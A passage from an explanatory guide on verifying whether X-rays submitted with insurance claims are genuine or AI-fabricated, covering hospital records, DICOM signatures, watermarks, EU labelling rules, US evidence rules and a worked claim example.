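The first step is to get the DICOM file directly from the hospital or clinic that took the X-ray, normally with the patient's written consent. The adjuster should look up the hospital's contact details independently, because a forged letterhead could include a false phone number. *AI-Generated Medical Records* (Caranante, 2026), an investigations company's guide for claims staff, recommends calling the provider's office and looking up its licence with the licensing board.

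The file normally contains the date and time, the make of the machine and an identification number unique to that image. If it shows the same wrist and fracture as the image the claimant sent, and the hospital confirms that it took the X-ray, the claimant's image is very probably real.

A DICOM file that the claimant hands over on a disc is weak evidence of where the X-ray came from, because ordinary software can edit text fields such as the date and machine name. The file is still worth having because the hospital can search for its identification numbers.

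Checking an X-ray with the clinic or hospital it supposedly came from can also fail. A clinic's confirmation is worthless if the clinic is part of the fraud. Somebody else may have used the claimant's name and insurance card, so the X-ray is real but shows another person's wrist. Hospitals also delete images after some years, so failing to find an old X-ray is weak evidence of fraud.

### Matching the image to other records

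A real X-ray leaves records in several places. The doctor's order usually has a number that also appears on the image and the report. The PACS logs when the image arrived and which device sent it. A radiologist signs a report, and the hospital sends a bill. A wrist X-ray in an emergency department might be ordered at 14:05, taken at 14:40, received by the PACS at 14:41 and reported at 15:20. Different people and machines create these records, so someone with only a fake image has none of them.

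Small mismatches are common in honest cases. The clock on an X-ray machine may be wrong, or the hospital may have registered an unconscious patient under a temporary name. A bigger problem is that hospitals also import images that patients bring from elsewhere, so the adjuster should ask whether the hospital took the X-ray itself. If it only imported the image, the adjuster has to send the same request to the clinic that took it.

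Caranante also suggests comparing the claim with pharmacy records and the dates the employer reports. The guide treats a complete package of documents as a warning sign, because doctors' offices usually send records bit by bit. That sign is weak, since many patients can now download their whole record from a website and forward it all at once.

Journal editors can't usually match an X-ray to a named patient, because authors have to remove names before they submit. An editor who doubts an image can instead ask the authors' institution to compare the published figure with the original file and confirm that the examination is in its records.

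### Other views, earlier images and a new X-ray

The hospital's folder often contains images that the claimant didn't send, such as the second view of the wrist or an X-ray from years earlier. If the claimant altered a real X-ray of their own wrist, the bones will match those in the hospital's images, but the hospital still has the original, which doesn't show the fracture.

A later X-ray is a strong check when the others fail, because a broken bone changes in known ways. During the first two weeks, the body removes damaged bone along the break, so the fracture line often becomes easier to see. New bone usually starts to appear after two to four weeks in adults and sooner in children. Over the following weeks, the line blurs and fills in. Near the wrist, much of the new bone forms inside the old, so it may show up as a whitish band instead of a lump. If a surgeon has fixed the fracture with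 a plate, there may be little new bone to see, but the plate will show clearly.

If a submitted X-ray shows a wide break in the wrist but another taken four weeks after the accident shows a perfectly normal wrist, the submitted image is very suspect. This comparison works less well for a hairline crack, which can heal almost without a trace, and poorly after a year or more, especially in children. It also can't show how the bone broke or whether it broke in the accident.

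A wrist X-ray exposes the patient to very little radiation, roughly as much as three hours of natural background, but a doctor should still decide whether the patient needs one. An extra X-ray is often unnecessary because doctors commonly repeat the X-ray after a week or two and again at about six weeks, and the adjuster can ask the hospital for those images.

### Digital signatures

RSNA reported two technical safeguards that would make it easier to establish where an X-ray came from. One is a cryptographic signature that identifies the technologist and is attached automatically by the X-ray machine when it takes the image. The other is an invisible watermark containing ownership or identity data.

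A signature starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different number. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The signer then encrypts the hash with a private key. Anyone can decrypt it with the matching public key and compare the result with a fresh hash of the file.

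In RSA, a widely used method, the public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third number, d. For a hash h, the signature s is

s = h^d mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. To check it, the recipient calculates s^e mod n, which should give h again.

With unrealistically small numbers, let n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and suppose the hash of an X-ray is 4. The machine calculates 4^7 = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33, so the signature is 16. Later, an insurer calculates 16^3 = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. If the file still has the hash 4, nobody has changed it. If someone has drawn a fracture into the image, its hash might be 9, and the check fails. The forger would need a new signature for 9, which requires d. Anyone can work out d here by splitting 33 into 3 × 11, but real keys commonly use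 an n of more than 600 digits, and nobody is known to have split one that large.

The medical image standard, DICOM, has long provided for digital signatures. DICOM (2026) sets out the RSA procedure, with a certificate that names the key's owner and an optional certified timestamp. DICOM (2024) describes a "creator" signature, which lets people verify that the pixels have not changed since the machine made the file. DICOM (2026) also describes a signature for a technician or physician, whom the system identifies by a login or smart card. The standard already contains most of what Tordjman and colleagues ask for.

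Hospitals seem to rarely use the DICOM creator signature, though. It is optional, and an insurer in 2026 should expect to receive unsigned files. A missing signature is therefore no reason for suspicion. JPG copies and screenshots can't contain a DICOM signature.

An insurer that does receive a signed file should check three things. The first is whose key was used to sign it. Each hospital decides how to issue certificates, and anyone can create one with a hospital's name on it, so the hospital has to confirm the key. The second is which parts of the file the signature covers, because the basic DICOM procedure leaves this open. If it covers the pixels but not the patient's name, someone could put a different name on a genuine image without invalidating the signature. The third is which hash function the signature uses. SHA-256 is safer than MD5 and SHA-1, two older functions that the standard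 still permits even though researchers have produced different files with the same hash under each.

A genuine X-ray can fail a signature check because compressing or cropping it for ordinary reasons changes its hash. A fake can also pass the check if it enters the system before signing, because the machine then signs the fake.

### Watermarks and Content Credentials

An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to an image's pixels. In a simple version, the software uses a secret key to choose +1 or −1 at random for every pixel and adds it to the pixel's brightness, a change of one shade that a person can't see. To look for the mark, a program subtracts the image's average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplies the result by that pixel's secret +1 or −1, and averages the products. Suppose the image has a million pixels whose brightness varies with a standard deviation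 of 20 shades. Without the watermark, the final average would typically be within about 20/√1,000,000 = 0.02 of zero, whereas with it the average would be about 1, fifty times as far from zero, so the program can easily detect the mark.

A simple watermark is a pattern that has to line up with the image's pixels to be detected, so cropping or tilting the image, or photographing it on a screen, can hide the watermark. Commercial watermarks are more robust, but enough processing can destroy any of them. Google puts a watermark called SynthID in the images its Gemini models generate and lets people check for it in the Gemini app. If the app doesn't find one, the image could still have come from another company's generator, or from Google's and lost its watermark.

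Hospitals could put watermarks in real X-rays instead, as Tordjman and colleagues suggest. This would change the pixels that doctors use for diagnosis, so developers would first have to show that the watermark doesn't hide or imitate disease. DICOM has no standard for such watermarks, and hospitals don't seem to use them routinely.

Content Credentials are a signed record attached to an image file that can list the software that made the image and any later edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the standard. OpenAI announced in March 2025 that images from GPT-4o would include this record. But a screenshot doesn't keep it, and many websites and messaging apps remove it. X-ray machines don't seem to produce Content Credentials, so a real X-ray will normally lack them too.

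Anyone who runs a downloadable generator such as RoentGen on their own computer can choose whether to add a watermark or credential to its images. A missing watermark or credential therefore does not prove that an X-ray is real or that it is AI-generated.

Finding a mark is much more informative than finding none. In March 2026, police in Cicero, New York, arrested a man who had claimed that ice from a police car had damaged his own car, according to *Man Accused of Using AI to Try to Scam N.Y. Police Department* (2026). His photo still had a visible Meta AI watermark. The police also went to his home, found no damage to the car, and reviewed footage that showed no ice build-up on the police car. The police chief said the man then admitted the report was false.

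The extra checks are even more important with an X-ray. A patient may ask a chatbot to brighten or straighten a phone picture of a real fracture, and the result may have the same mark as an image of an invented fracture. The mark shows that an AI tool produced the file, but not that the fracture is false.

### Labelling duties in the EU

More images should have marks now than a year ago, because the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide image generators must mark the output in a form that software can read, and organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that a package of amendments postponed other parts of the Act but kept this date. Generators already on the market had a grace period until 2 December 2026 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026), which covered only the marking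 duty, according to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*. That duty now applies to older generators as well.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes practical steps companies can take to comply. The code is voluntary, but Jones Day, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance.

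These rules will help most when someone uses a mainstream chatbot and doesn't think about marks. The duty to disclose deepfakes doesn't cover private, non-professional use of AI, so a claimant who fakes an X-ray at home probably falls outside it. Even if it applied, someone willing to commit insurance fraud is unlikely to add a label.

### False images inside a hospital's system

Asking the hospital works only if the hospital's files are sound. If an intruder has inserted or altered an image in the PACS, the hospital will send the false image in good faith.

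It is technically possible to intercept and alter scans on a hospital network. Mirsky and colleagues did this to CT scans in 2019, in a covert test at a working hospital that had given permission. Criminals also regularly break into hospital networks to steal data or demand a ransom.

There is little sign, however, that criminals have planted false images, and no hospital seems to have publicly confirmed a case. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* found very little evidence linking medical deepfakes to patient harm. This is only mildly reassuring, because hospitals don't routinely check their images for tampering. For an ordinary injury claim, breaking into a hospital's systems would involve a lot of trouble and risk for a modest payment. An insurer should consider this possibility mainly when a lot of money is at stake or the hospital has reported an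 intrusion.

If an intruder has gained access to the PACS, the best evidence comes from outside it. The X-ray machine may have its own record of the exposure, and the patient or another doctor may have received a copy before the intrusion. A log on a separate system is more useful than one the intruder could have edited. If the injury would still be visible, a new X-ray at a different hospital removes the need to authenticate the old one.

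If every X-ray machine digitally signed its images and the PACS verified the signatures, an image planted later would be detectable because it lacked a valid one. This check would miss an image that an intruder changed after it left the detector but before it was signed, so the machine should sign as early as possible.

### What US courts require

US federal courts set a low bar for admitting an X-ray. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. One accepted way to meet this standard is to show that a process or system produces accurate results, and the official notes to that provision, Rule 901(b)(9), have given X-rays as a familiar example since the 1970s. The essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a law professor's call to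 abolish the provision. The provision is weak against deepfakes because proof that a hospital's machine works properly is irrelevant if the image never came from that machine.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal courts' evidence rules, decided in May that it did not need to amend Rule 901 for deepfakes yet. It had found few cases, and only 15 judges in a survey had dealt with the issue. That is 1.6% of the 931 judges surveyed, a total reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

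The committee nevertheless prepared a draft, Rule 901(c), in case the courts need one later. It has two steps:

1. The party that calls an item a deepfake must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated it. Merely claiming so does not suffice.
2. The party offering the item must then convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

The draft rule and its notes put the second burden on the party offering the item, so the one sentence in the committee's report that puts it on the challenger seems to be a mistake. The challenger would also have to give notice before trial. The committee adds in the notes that courts can already exclude general arguments that no image can be trusted any more.

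According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee planned to discuss the draft with experts in October. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project on AI evidence. Federal courts therefore still use the ordinary rule.

*Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes a recent case, *State v. Amyda*, in which the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a conviction for sexual abuse that rested partly on a video. The police never found the device that recorded it, but the victim recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the court held that this was enough. The defence had pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated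 this video.

An X-ray is harder to authenticate in that way, because patients can't recognise their own bones. The natural witness is the hospital's record keeper, who can confirm the file. An insurer challenging an X-ray also needs specific evidence, such as a statement from the hospital that it never examined the claimant. A radiologist's remark that the bones look too smooth might not satisfy the first step of the draft rule, and it shouldn't persuade a jury on its own.

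When an expert relies on a detector's output in court, the existing Rule 702 requires reliable methods. The committee's draft Rule 707 would extend that requirement to AI output that a party offers without an expert. Judges would consider whether the training data suit the case and whether anyone has validated the software in similar circumstances. A detector that flags 59% of real X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital would be hard to defend on both points. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest.

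### Advice to insurers

The law firm Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (January 2026) gives guidance on pictures of damaged cars and flooded homes. It suggests asking for several photos from different angles, requesting the original files, using detection software, inspecting the damage by live video and making more visits in person. For X-rays, the nearest equivalents are a second view, the hospital's DICOM file and a medical examination. A video call is of little use because it can show a plaster cast but not a broken bone.

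Debevoise warns insurers that overcorrecting could badly delay honest claims or lead to wrongful denials. This matters even more for X-rays than for car photos. Most people whose X-rays a radiologist flags are probably honest, and some need the money for treatment.

A claim supported by a false image may still be partly genuine. Many property policies become void if the customer intentionally misrepresents an important fact, but the insurer must prove intent, and a customer with some real loss may sue for unfair treatment. Regulators may also object if an insurer's controls flag many legitimate claims. According to Debevoise, insurers therefore often pay the undisputed amount and deny only the inflated part when the proof isn't definitive. They may deny the whole claim when the signs of fraud are strong, and they consider going to the police or a fraud bureau about people who repeatedly submit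 clearly fraudulent claims. Some US states, including New York, require insurers to report fraud.

### A worked claim

Suppose a driver files a claim with her own insurer after a collision, for $1,800 in damage to her car and $4,000 for a broken wrist. An inspector has seen the damage to the car. For the wrist, the driver has sent a phone photo of an X-ray on a screen, and the adjuster thinks the fracture line looks too clean.

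If 1% of such X-rays are fake and the adjuster can spot fakes as well as the average radiologist in Tordjman's study, the chance that this one is fake is now about 3.4%. That justifies only a few questions. The adjuster keeps the message and the picture exactly as they arrived, because resaving the file could remove a mark. The insurer pays the $1,800 and asks her for the name of the hospital, the date and her written consent to request the records. It could ask any claimant for these, so the letter doesn't need to mention fraud.

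Suppose the hospital finds no record of her. Hospitals sometimes fail to find real patients because of a misspelt name, a wrong birth date or a visit to another branch. If that happens with 2% of genuine examinations, and the hospital finds no record for 99% of fakes, a missing record is about 50 times as likely if the X-ray is fake, and it raises the chance of a fake from 3.4% to about 64%. (The 2% and 99% are assumptions, and each insurer would have to find out its own figures.) If the insurer denied every claim at this point, more than a third of the people it turned down would have a real X-ray. The adjuster should therefore ask the hospital to search again under other spellings and at other branches, and ask the driver for her bill and discharge papers. If she has seen a doctor since, the follow-up X-rays would also help.

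Other answers call for different decisions:

| What the adjuster learns | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital took the X-ray, and the order, report and second view match | The X-ray is real | Pay for the wrist, if the rest of the claim is in order |
| The picture has an AI mark, but the hospital's original shows the same fracture | She used an AI tool to improve a phone picture | Pay, using the original as the record |
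| The hospital's X-ray from that day shows the same wrist without a fracture | Someone altered the picture, or she sent the wrong file | Ask her to explain, and refer the claim to the fraud investigators if she can't |
| The clinic has closed and nobody can find the images | Unknown | Decide on the bills, the doctor's notes and a new X-ray, if a doctor agrees to one |
| Two searches find nothing, she has no papers, and an X-ray after four weeks shows a normal wrist | The fracture was probably invented | Deny the $4,000 and refer the claim |

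In the last case, the denial letter should cite the missing examination and the normal follow-up X-ray, because she can dispute those with documents. She has no practical way to disprove an adjuster's impression that the fracture looked too clean.
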